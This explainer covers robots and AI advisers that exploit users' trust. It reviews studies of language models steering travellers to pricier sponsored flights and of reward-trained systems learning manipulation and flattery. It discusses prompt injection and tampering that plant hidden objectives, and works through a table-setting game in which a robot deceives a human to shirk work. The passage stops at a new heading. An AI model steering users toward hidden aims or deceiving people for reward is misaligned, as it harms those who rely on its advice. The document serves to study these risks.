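# Robots and AI systems that exploit people's trust in their advice

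## What does it mean for a robot or AI system to exploit trust in its advice?

Robots and AI systems advise people on what to buy, where to invest and how to handle a quarrel, and people often follow the advice. A system exploits their trust when it steers someone towards an option that serves an aim other than their own, and they go along because they expect good advice. That aim can come from the company that runs the system, from an outsider who has tampered with it, or from the way its developers trained it. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers study the problem, usually as manipulation, persuasion or conflicted advice.

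Suppose a customer asks a travel website's AI assistant for a flight on a fixed route and date, without knowing which flights exist. The assistant can offer two flights. One costs nearly twice as much as the other, and its airline pays the website a commission on each ticket. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in this situation. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favor the sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers wrote the customers' requests themselves, so the test does not measure how many people would buy the recommended flight. This commercial motive is common. For example, shopping websites that charge sellers a share of the price earn more whenever a customer picks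 the more expensive version of a product (*Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, 2026).

The assistant in this case is an adviser, meaning a robot or AI system that recommends an option but leaves the final choice to the user. Trust is the user's expectation that the advice is good. Reliance is how far the user's decision follows the advice, and it shows in behaviour. The two often go together, but a traveller in a hurry may rely on an assistant they hardly trust, and a traveller who trusts the assistant may still pick another flight. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong or against the user's interest when the user could have done better without it. To show overreliance, researchers therefore need to compare users with people who decide without advice.

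The travel website also has a conflict of interest, because it gains from a choice that is worse for the user. The conflict alone doesn't show that the advice is biased, since a website can earn commissions and still recommend the cheapest flight. If the assistant does pursue the commission and nobody has told the user, it has a hidden objective. Disclosure can also be partial. In an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), some investors learned that a bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it.

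On a search page, users can scroll past sponsored results or block them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that in a conversation, the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them, so the user's trust in the answer carries over to the promotion. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people believe a speaker more readily when the speaker seems trustworthy and expert. That evidence concerns human speakers, and they say only that it may extend to AI assistants.

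### Three origins of bad advice

An adviser can be wrong without exploiting anyone's trust. Language models are prone to confabulation, which means producing plausible but false statements. A user who believes one may lose a lot, but this isn't exploitation, because no competing aim shaped the advice. The same is true of human advisers. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers may put their own money into the costly products they recommend to clients. A bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence of exploitation until one knows what else the adviser could have done.

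An AI system can also give bad advice because it was instructed to. Greubel and colleagues told a chatbot to promote the worse of two investment funds to participants. Incompetence was a poor explanation for its advice, because in a separate test the same chatbot chose correctly 99% of the time when asked neutrally to find the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts. In commercial use, the instruction would normally come from the provider, but it can also come from an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the system malicious text, and tampering, in which someone interferes with the system's development and can plant a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they disagree about whether attackers could get past a real developer's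 security measures.

Finally, training or planning can produce exploitative advice that nobody asked for. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant that its developers train to keep users engaged. Without being told to, it might withhold information about the risks of excessive exercise, or play on a user's worries about their body, until the user gets injured. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that models can also learn manipulation from human writing, which contains plenty of it. Exploitative advice can also come from planning. A robot that calculates which action best achieves its goal needs a human model, meaning assumptions about how a person will react. If the model predicts that the person will follow any suggestion, the robot may calculate that a misleading one serves its goal best.

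Much of this depends on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Over many rounds the system acquires a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that gets a high total reward. For a shopping assistant, the action could be a recommendation and the reward could be 1 if the user buys and 0 otherwise. This reward does not reflect whether the purchase was good for the user unless the developers include that. If flattering descriptions of a poor product sell it more often, they get more reward and become more frequent. Many chatbots are trained with a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is trained to score well on those predictions. Because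 the score is based on approval, an answer that only seems good can score as well as one that is good. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but one that maximises reward over many steps can shift the user gradually.

A system that makes an honest error does not exploit the user's trust, but one that favours its provider does, whether it was instructed to or learned to in training. Real cases can mix these origins. In the flight test, all models received the same kind of suggestion, yet Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The gap presumably reflects how the developers had built and trained each model. Both developers have since released newer models. Confident mistakes can also have mixed origins. Carroll and colleagues mention that chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong,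 possibly because the people who rated their answers preferred that tone. The mistake would then be honest, but training would have rewarded the tone that makes users accept it.

### Definitions of manipulation

Most research on the subject uses the word manipulation, and its authors do not agree on what it covers. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions by four elements:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
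- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This is meant as a description of how the system works, with no claim about a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one proposal, the person would have been better off, on balance, had the system not acted as it did.

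A system may have an incentive to exploit people's trust but never act on it, because it was trained too briefly or on too little data.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, focuses instead on what the influence does to a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The paper derives two kinds of harm from this distinction. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, and on this account manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the loss that may follow from the resulting belief or choice. An assistant that conceals a fare to make a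 comparison look better does process harm even if the traveller checks the price elsewhere and buys the cheaper ticket. In their experiments, the researchers measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and outcome harm by tracking changes in people's beliefs and behaviour.

Definitions of manipulation differ mainly on whether it requires intent. Among those Carroll and colleagues review, Susser and coauthors' definition requires the manipulator to act intentionally. Baron's requires only an intention to achieve some aim, together with recklessness about how. Kenton and coauthors' definition, written for language models, leaves intent out. A definition without intent counts a system as a manipulator even if it stumbles on a harmful trick just once while trying actions at random. Requiring intent means somebody has to measure it. Under one proposed test, roughly,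 a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them, given its own picture of the world and its own goals. This test is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can read its picture of the world directly from the model.

Google DeepMind's publications are inconsistent about whether manipulation requires intent. The word "deliberately" in Akbulut and colleagues' definition seems to require it, yet manipulative cues can be counted without establishing what the model was aiming at. Gabriel and colleagues accept that manipulation by an AI system may be intended by its developers or result from a badly specified objective. For advice, the most useful standard seems to be something like Baron's recklessness, applied to the people who build and run the adviser. If a company trains an assistant on sales and never checks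 whether customers end up worse off, their trust works against them even if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone. Intent matters more for blame, and legal definitions differ in how they treat it.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Gabriel and colleagues say manipulation is commonly covert but don't require it to be. They also note that awareness comes in degrees. In advertising, for example, a user who sees the word "Sponsored" beside a product knows that somebody is promoting it, but may have no idea how the chatbot has slanted the comparison. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as covert influence towards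 hidden objectives.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that every apparent manipulation is clearly harmful. Changing the default answer on organ donor forms, for example, greatly raises registrations by relying on people's inertia, and many would call the result good. One can reply that the change still bypasses people's deliberation, which is what process harm means. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

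### How researchers decide that a choice is worse

Outcome harm requires a verdict on the choice itself. The cleanest verdict is available when one option is dominated, meaning that it is worse than an available alternative in every possible outcome. Greubel and colleagues built such a choice from two funds that follow the same fictitious stock index. An investor pays in an amount *x* in each of six periods. The fund takes a fixed commission *β* from every payment and a share *α* of the accumulated value at the end, so the final payout is

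(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × *G*,

where *G* depends only on how the index moves. Because *G* is the same for both funds, it cannot affect which one pays more. One fund charged a commission of 2 units and a final fee of 9%, the other 6 units and 3%. For someone who pays in 100 units per period, the first two factors give 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for the second, so the second wins whether the market rises or falls. Below about 66.7 units the order reverses. No assumption about the investor's appetite for risk enters the verdict.

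The weakness is that such choices are rare. The researchers had to make investors fix *x* before seeing the exact fees, and they invented the funds. Real markets do have dominated products, such as index funds that charge more than others for essentially the same investment. But most purchases involve trading price against quality, convenience or taste, so no option is worse in every respect.

When no option is dominated, experts or the researchers themselves can rank the options in advance. Sabour and colleagues gave each of their scenarios four options and labelled one as optimal and three as harmful. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were products that did not exist, were excessive or created dependence. In the emotional scenarios, they were poor ways of coping (withdrawal, venting and self-blame). The great advantage of this method is that it can be used for decisions that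 have no price. But it replaces the user's judgement with an outsider's, and the ranking may ignore reasons that come from the user's family or job. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so nobody suffered the supposed harm.

Even money, which looks like a more neutral measure, is hard to interpret when products differ in other ways, because a higher price may buy something the user wants. Wu and colleagues could treat the more expensive flight as worse because price was the main difference between the flights. Salvi and colleagues ran into this problem with real books. They picked the sponsored titles at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be worse than the rest, and then let participants exchange their chosen book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between people whom a chatbot had actively steered and people who had used an ordinary search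 page. Steering changed which book people took but did not measurably reduce its value to them.

That result does not fully rule out that the chatbot exploited people's trust. Participants valued the book after the sales talk, which may have raised their valuation, and the test detects a change only if it moves someone's valuation across the $1 threshold. At least some people thought less of their choice after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. When the researchers offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

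Behavioural change is an even looser measure. Akbulut and colleagues use it as a proxy for outcome harm, partly because deliberately causing participants real harm would be unethical. They call what it measures "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments also change behaviour.

All these measures are hard to apply when nobody has recorded what the user wants. In the simulated shopping test of *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the platform influences the sale through its questions. It asks about a feature on which the sponsored product excels, the user answers truthfully, and a recommender that has no information about the sponsorship picks the product that fits the answer. If the user cared more about a feature that never came up, the choice is worse for them, but the conversation contains no record of that preference. The test also includes cases in which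 the sponsored product is the best one for the user, and there the same slanted question doesn't make the outcome worse.

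## How readily do people follow advice from robots and AI systems?

An adviser with a hidden objective benefits only if people act on its recommendations. Most experiments on whether people follow such advice have used advisers with nothing to gain, so they measure the influence an exploiter would start with. The results vary widely. In a staged fire, almost everyone followed a robot, including people who had just watched it get lost. In an experiment on charitable giving, people rated a chatbot as far more trustworthy than a human adviser, but gave about as much as people who had received no advice.

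### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the weight of advice

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them against other available information. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance from either an AI system or a human. People with a more positive attitude towards AI did worse, but only if their guidance came from the AI system.

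*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) defines algorithm aversion as unwillingness to accept advice or decisions made by algorithms, and distinguishes two reasons for it. Some people believe that an algorithm is less able than a human, and others dislike choosing an algorithm even if they think it is just as able. Seeing that the advice is good should weaken the belief, but may not weaken the dislike. Some psychologists use the term more narrowly, for people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The opposite tendency, following an algorithm more readily than a human, is called algorithm appreciation.

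To measure reliance more finely than with a yes or no, researchers ask for a decision twice, once before the advice and once after it. The weight of advice is then

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose someone plans to invest £40 out of £100, the adviser recommends £80, and the person ends up investing £60. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, so the advice moved them halfway. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the adviser recommends what the person had already planned, the formula divides by zero, and nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply agreed with it. The weight also does not measure how good the advice was, so a high weight alone does not show overreliance.

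Giving advice only partial weight protects people less than it might seem to, because an adviser can exaggerate its recommendation to compensate. The formula implies that the final decision equals the initial plan plus the weight times the gap between the advice and the plan. An adviser that wants the person above to invest £70 can therefore recommend £100, expecting them to move halfway from their plan to that amount. This assumes that people give extreme advice the same weight as moderate advice, but they may well give it less.

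### A robot in a staged fire

In 2016 Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard, Alan Wagner and colleagues published *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, probably the best-known experiment on following a robot. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and asked them to follow a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

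While the volunteers completed a survey and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs above it.

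All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller trials with different kinds of failure. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left through the marked exit. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

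The researchers had expected people to stop following a robot that had proved unreliable. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure, which people trust more readily under time pressure. Wagner adds that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they do. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did stop trusting a robot after it had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used this kind of simulation. People found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to let a robot guide them. If the smoke and the alarm explain the difference, a simulation on a screen will tend to underestimate how readily people follow a robot in a real emergency.

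Another explanation is that the volunteers were obeying the experimenters, who had asked them to follow this robot inside a university building. A volunteer who suspected a drill also risked nothing by going where it pointed. The researchers did not compare the robot with a human guide or a lit arrow on the wall, so the experiment can't show that a robot has any special authority. I would expect volunteers to be less obedient if a stranger's robot gave the directions.

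This objection matters less for exploitation than for psychology. A robot in a hospital or a shop would also get authority from the institution that put it there. If people follow the robot because they trust its owner, an owner with a conflict of interest can still exploit that trust.

Explanations can make people rely on a robot even more. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) put people in a simulated emergency where a guide robot went one way and a crowd of animated figures went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. Designers often add explanations so that users can check advice, but people in a burning building can rarely do so, and a false explanation might persuade them as well as a true one.

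### Encouragement and social pressure from robots

In a fire, people have seconds to decide and little idea of the right answer. *The robot made me do it* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2020) describes a calmer experiment, in which a robot urged people to take more risk. 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, each inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen by pressing a key. Each press added a penny to a temporary bank. Students could collect the money at any point, but they lost the money for any balloon that burst first. One group worked alone. A second had Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, in the room, but it gave only the instructions. In the third, Pepper also made encouraging remarks, such as "Why did you stop pumping?", whenever a student stopped before 50 pumps or a balloon burst.

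The encouraged group's median number of pumps was 23% higher than that of the students who worked alone and 22% higher than that of the students with the silent robot. Its median number of burst balloons was 38% higher than that of either other group. Yet the encouraged students also earned an average of 20% more than those who worked alone.

The rules of the game explain why. The chance of bursting was 1 in 128 at the first pump, 1 in 127 at the second, and so on, so a balloon survives *n* pumps with probability (128 − *n*)/128. Someone who always stops at *n* therefore earns on average

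*n* × (128 − *n*) / 128

pence per balloon. That comes to 23 pence for stopping at 30 pumps, 30 pence at 50, and a maximum of 32 pence at 64. Because the robot objected only when people stopped before 50, it was pushing them towards the best stopping point. The experiment thus shows influence that happened to help. It leaves open whether students would have kept pumping if the robot had urged them past 64, where each further pump lowers the average payout.

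Hanoch and colleagues also looked at what students did after a balloon burst. Those who worked alone pumped the next one less (a median of 0.81 times their earlier number of pumps), while the encouraged students did not cut back. The researchers conclude that the robot's encouragement seemed to override direct experience. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the students with the silent robot did not cut back significantly either.

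Pepper gave the instructions in both robot groups, including the one where it then stayed silent, so its presence as the experimenters' representative cannot explain the extra pumping. But students may still have taken its remarks as a hint of what the researchers wanted. The stakes were pennies and the sample was mostly young women, so the effect may differ in size for other people or larger risks.

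How a robot presents itself also matters, and authority does not always help. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had a Pepper robot try to persuade people to change their answers on difficult attention and memory tasks. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than when it acted as if it were in charge, and when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. This counts somewhat against the idea that people followed the robot in the staged fire because of its authority, though a memory task lacks the time pressure that Robinette's team thought was important.

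Alexander Aroyo and colleagues studied something closer to actual exploitation in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018). Participants played a treasure hunt with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, which asked them personal questions, offered hints and finally suggested that they gamble their winnings. They tended to disclose the information, follow the hints and take the gamble. This was a laboratory game, however, and people may guard their personal information more carefully elsewhere.

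Experiments testing whether people conform when a group of robots unanimously gives a wrong answer have produced mixed results. Hanoch and colleagues cite one in which participants conformed to human peers but not to robots, another in which adults did conform to robots, and a third in which young children conformed but adults resisted. Participants in those tasks could often see the right answer for themselves, unlike most people who need advice.

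### Investment advice from AI systems

Software advisers have no body and no official sign, and many people say they would rather ask a human. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) describes a survey in which 3,600 people in the United States imagined getting advice about the stock market from human experts, AI, or both working together. They preferred the human forecasts, though none of them had to invest anything.

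The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether people's preferences for human or AI advisers affect their decisions about real money. Their three experiments, with more than 1,250 people, were published in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* and are summarised in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026). Participants first said whether they would rather have a human or an AI adviser, and most chose the human. They then studied some investments and made a provisional decision. After a randomly assigned human or AI adviser gave a recommendation, they could change the amount they had invested.

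In all three experiments, participants gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's. One experiment also measured trust in AI. Participants who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), gives more detail on what are probably two of the three experiments. One had 138 people invest over 32 rounds, and the other had 578 people invest over 26. Participants slightly preferred a human adviser, averaging about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so the investor who planned to put in £40 and heard a recommendation of £80 would have ended at about £57.

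The poster also reports an exception to the finding that attitudes make no difference. People who strongly preferred human advisers gave more weight to human advice than to AI advice, and people who strongly preferred AI did the reverse. Musso and Kappes still conclude that preferences "barely matter", and they found that people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. A firm dislike of AI may therefore protect people somewhat, but the mild reluctance that most participants reported offers little protection.

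These results do not show that participants relied too much on the advice, because the psychologists did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or profitable. Giving the advice a weight of 0.43 could have either gained or lost participants money.

In the three experiments with real payments in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025), 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were consistently more satisfied with them. The difference shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, which Merkle attributes to outcomes distracting people from the quality of the recommendation. Yet most participants picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until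 they see a recommendation.

Unlike the City St George's experiments, Merkle's let the content of the advice differ along with its source, so the advantage may come from better-written recommendations rather than trust in machines. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports a similar change outside finance, where people felt more positively about ethical advice from AI once they had seen how good it could be. This reaction is reasonable as long as users can judge the quality of advice by reading it. An adviser that hides a bias in a well-argued recommendation would benefit from the same reaction.

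### Trusted advice that changed nothing

In the investment experiments, people had doubts about AI but followed its advice anyway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and had to decide in advance how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's decision and told everyone truthfully whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Of the 572 people in the final sample, roughly 420 made a donation decision, and the rest served as human advisers.

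Participants rated the chatbot more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also found its advice more convincing. But average donations did not differ statistically significantly between participants who received AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) or no advice (£30.40).

The evidence that AI advice had no effect is modest. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the observed donations were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect, compared with no advice, as they would be if it had one. The true effect, calculated from the reported statistics, could be anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more. A £10 decrease would be a third of the average donation.

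When asked directly how it would split £97, the chatbot's model gave all of it to charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it named an amount 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated each participant's views. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone.

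Advice that is close to what people already plan to do can change their decisions only slightly. Suppose someone planned to give £27 and the chatbot suggested £36.70. If they gave the suggestion a weight of 0.43, as in the investment experiments, they would donate about £4 more, a difference that an experiment of this size could easily miss. Had the chatbot recommended the full £97, the same weight would have raised the donation by £30. The unchanged donations are therefore compatible with participants giving the chatbot's suggestions as much weight as the investors gave the advice they received.

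With both kinds of adviser, participants who felt that the adviser agreed with them were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them. A chatbot could build trust by agreeing with people on matters where it has no stake, then use that trust to influence a choice where it does. Maier and colleagues could not test this because they studied a single conversation.

### Why the results differ

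Studies disagree partly because they ask people different questions. Some ask people to choose between a human and an AI adviser without seeing the advice, while others ask them to decide what to do with a specific recommendation. Algorithm aversion appears mostly when people choose an adviser. In Merkle's experiments, similar participants showed aversion to algorithms when they picked an adviser and appreciation when they read the advice.

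How readily people follow advice also depends on the task and on how firm their views are. Most participants in an investment game cannot work out which answers are better, so it is sensible for them to give an adviser some weight. How much to give to charity depends on what a person values. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the amount participants named before the chat accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. But an adviser that pushes in one direction can still sway people on questions of values. The same paper cites an experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it.

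AI advisers may be more persuasive than human ones on opinions that people hold lightly. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial opinion. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed.

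Landes et al. (2026), who study moral advice, distinguish between being convinced by an AI's reasons and deferring to the AI. It is worrying when someone agrees with an AI because they have stopped arguing. They have not necessarily deferred to it, but they are less likely to notice a bad reason.

The effect of real stakes is harder to assess. Musso and Kappes, Merkle, and Maier and colleagues all attached real money to the decision, so the presence of money alone cannot explain why their results differ. The amount may not matter much either. In an experiment with 384 people for a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts found that higher stakes did not change the weight participants gave to AI investment advice. However, participants in these experiments stood to lose only prize money they did not have beforehand, which is different from losing their savings.

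Evidence from outside such games is less favourable to AI. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. People generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but this preference faded when they only judged the advice as bystanders. For instance, they were more likely to adopt a health plan recommended by a human, though they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to act. In the investment experiments, however, participants had to act on the advice and still followed the AI at least as much as they followed humans. One possible reason is that people want empathy in health advice but calculation in investment advice.

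But a field experiment with customers of a European savings bank suggests this cannot be the whole explanation. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), customers followed investment advice more when it came from a human adviser and an AI together than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. The adviser may catch a bad recommendation, but if they pass it on unexamined, the customer's trust in a person they know makes the AI's advice more influential than it would have been alone.

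## When is misleading a trusting person the best strategy for a robot?

A hidden researcher steered the robot in the staged fire, so the robot pursued no objective. A robot that plans its own actions can sometimes earn the most reward by misleading a person. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) worked out when this happens, using the example of a robot and a human setting a table together.

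The human tells the robot to bring two plates from the kitchen. The robot could carry both, but it brings only one so that the human will wrongly conclude that it can't carry two and take over some of the work. The human believes this and fetches the second plate. The human decides what to do by watching the robot, much as a user decides by listening to advice, although this robot never recommends anything and so is not strictly an adviser.

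Here, trust means only that the human assumes the robot acts to get the job done, and never to change what the human believes.

### Four models of the human

Losey and Sadigh model the situation as a two-player game. At each step, both players see the state of the world, which in the plate example is the number of plates on the table. They act at the same time, and each receives a reward. A number called θr describes the robot's objective, and θh describes the human's. The higher a player's number, the more carrying plates reduces that player's reward. The robot knows both numbers, but the human knows only θh and has to infer θr from what the robot does. The human starts with a belief, which gives each possible value of θr a probability, and revises it after every action.

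The robot's best action depends on how it models the human, and Losey and Sadigh compare four such models. A conservative robot acts as if the human already knew θr, so it never takes advantage of the human's ignorance. Under this model, both players follow a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. An optimistic robot assumes it can make the human believe any value of θr.

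In the other two models, the human's belief changes with evidence. A rational human (the paper calls this model Bayesian) revises the belief by the rules of probability and realises that the robot may be choosing its actions to influence that belief. A trusting human also learns from the robot's actions, but reads each one as the action of a conservative robot. When a single plate arrives, the trusting human considers which robots would bring one plate if they had no reason to mislead anyone, while the rational human considers which robots would do so knowing how people react to it.

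The trusting model makes the robot's planning much easier. With a rational human, the robot's best plan depends on how the human interprets its actions, and that interpretation depends on the robot's plan, so the robot has to solve for both together. A trusting human's interpretation is fixed in advance. The robot first computes what a conservative robot would do for every possible value of θr. It then predicts the human's next action by working out the human's best response, averaged over the human's current beliefs. It does this for every possible combination of plates and beliefs.

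The human is now a predictable part of the robot's surroundings, so the robot faces a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which a single agent chooses a series of actions to maximise its total reward. Unusually, the state includes the human's belief as well as the number of plates. The robot can therefore change that belief to reach its goal, just as it might move a chair out of the way. If a false belief leads to more reward, ordinary planning will find the actions that produce it.

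Computing the equilibria works for small problems, but Losey and Sadigh note that it quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible states and actions grows, so a real robot would need an approximation. They also give the robot its model of the human, whereas other systems learn theirs from data.

### The plate example in numbers

The game lasts two steps. In each step a player can bring zero, one or two plates, and a prohibitive penalty stops both from carrying at once. At the end, each player earns 1 for every plate on the table, whoever brought it, minus the cost of their own carrying. For the robot this gives

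reward = plates on the table − θr × (*a*² + *b*²),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of plates it carried in the first and second steps. The human's reward has the same form with θh. In the case that Losey and Sadigh examine, θr is 0.2 and θh is 0.25.

Because the number of plates is squared, the penalty is θ for bringing one plate in a step and 4θ for bringing two, so the second plate adds 3θ. A player working alone would therefore bring two plates per step if θ is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is above 1. Both players here have a θ below 1/3, so it is worth it for either to bring two at a time, and they only have to settle who does it. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot carries the plates when both players know this.

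The conservative robot brings two plates in each step. Its reward is 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the human, who carries nothing, gets 4.

The robot facing a trusting human brings one plate and then stops. A conservative robot would bring a single plate only if θr were between 1/3 and 1, so the human concludes that the robot finds carrying hard and brings two plates in the second step. The table ends up with three plates. The robot's reward is 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8, and the human's is 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. By misleading the human, the robot gains 0.4, while the human loses 2 and the table has one fewer plate.

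To deceive the human, the robot has to bring the first plate. If it brought nothing, the human would still carry two plates in the second step, but the robot's reward would be only 2. The optimistic robot does not account for this. It plans for a human who carries two plates in both steps, which would give it a reward of 4, but a human who has to learn from the robot's behaviour would not start carrying two plates early enough.

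| Human model | Values of θr the human expects | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | – | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | – | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 0 to 1.5, equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | 0 to 1.5, equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | mostly low | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
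| Trusting | mostly low | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A rational human can also be misled. Carrying all four plates earns a robot 4 − 8θr, and carrying one earns it 3 − θr if the human then takes over, so one plate is the better choice for any θr above 1/7. A rational human can work this out too, and on seeing the robot bring one plate infers only that θr lies between 1/7 and 1. If they initially thought every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, their average estimate is now 4/7. The trusting human, who has ruled out everything below 1/3, arrives at 2/3. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both humans carry the plates. The rational human knows that some robots bring one plate as a bluff, but only two in nine of the robots that would bring one plate are bluffing, and the human cannot tell which.

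The result changes if the human starts out expecting θr to be low, because most robots probably carry plates easily. The trusting human still takes a single plate at face value and raises their estimate to 0.43. The rational human's estimate would be only 0.22, well below 1/3, so they would leave the carrying to the robot. The robot predicts this and brings the rational human all four plates. The rational human now gets 4 and the trusting human gets 2.

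Suspicion therefore protects people only if they also have a good idea of what the robot can do. A customer who asks an assistant for a flight without knowing which flights exist is like the human for whom every value was equally likely. The customer may well suspect that the assistant earns a commission, but a high price could also mean that there are no cheaper flights.

The example also depends on the convention that the robot carries when both players know each other's objectives. If the convention were that the human carries, the robot would get its best result by being honest and would gain nothing from a bluff. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that real people and robots may not settle on the same convention.

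### A misleading robot that helped

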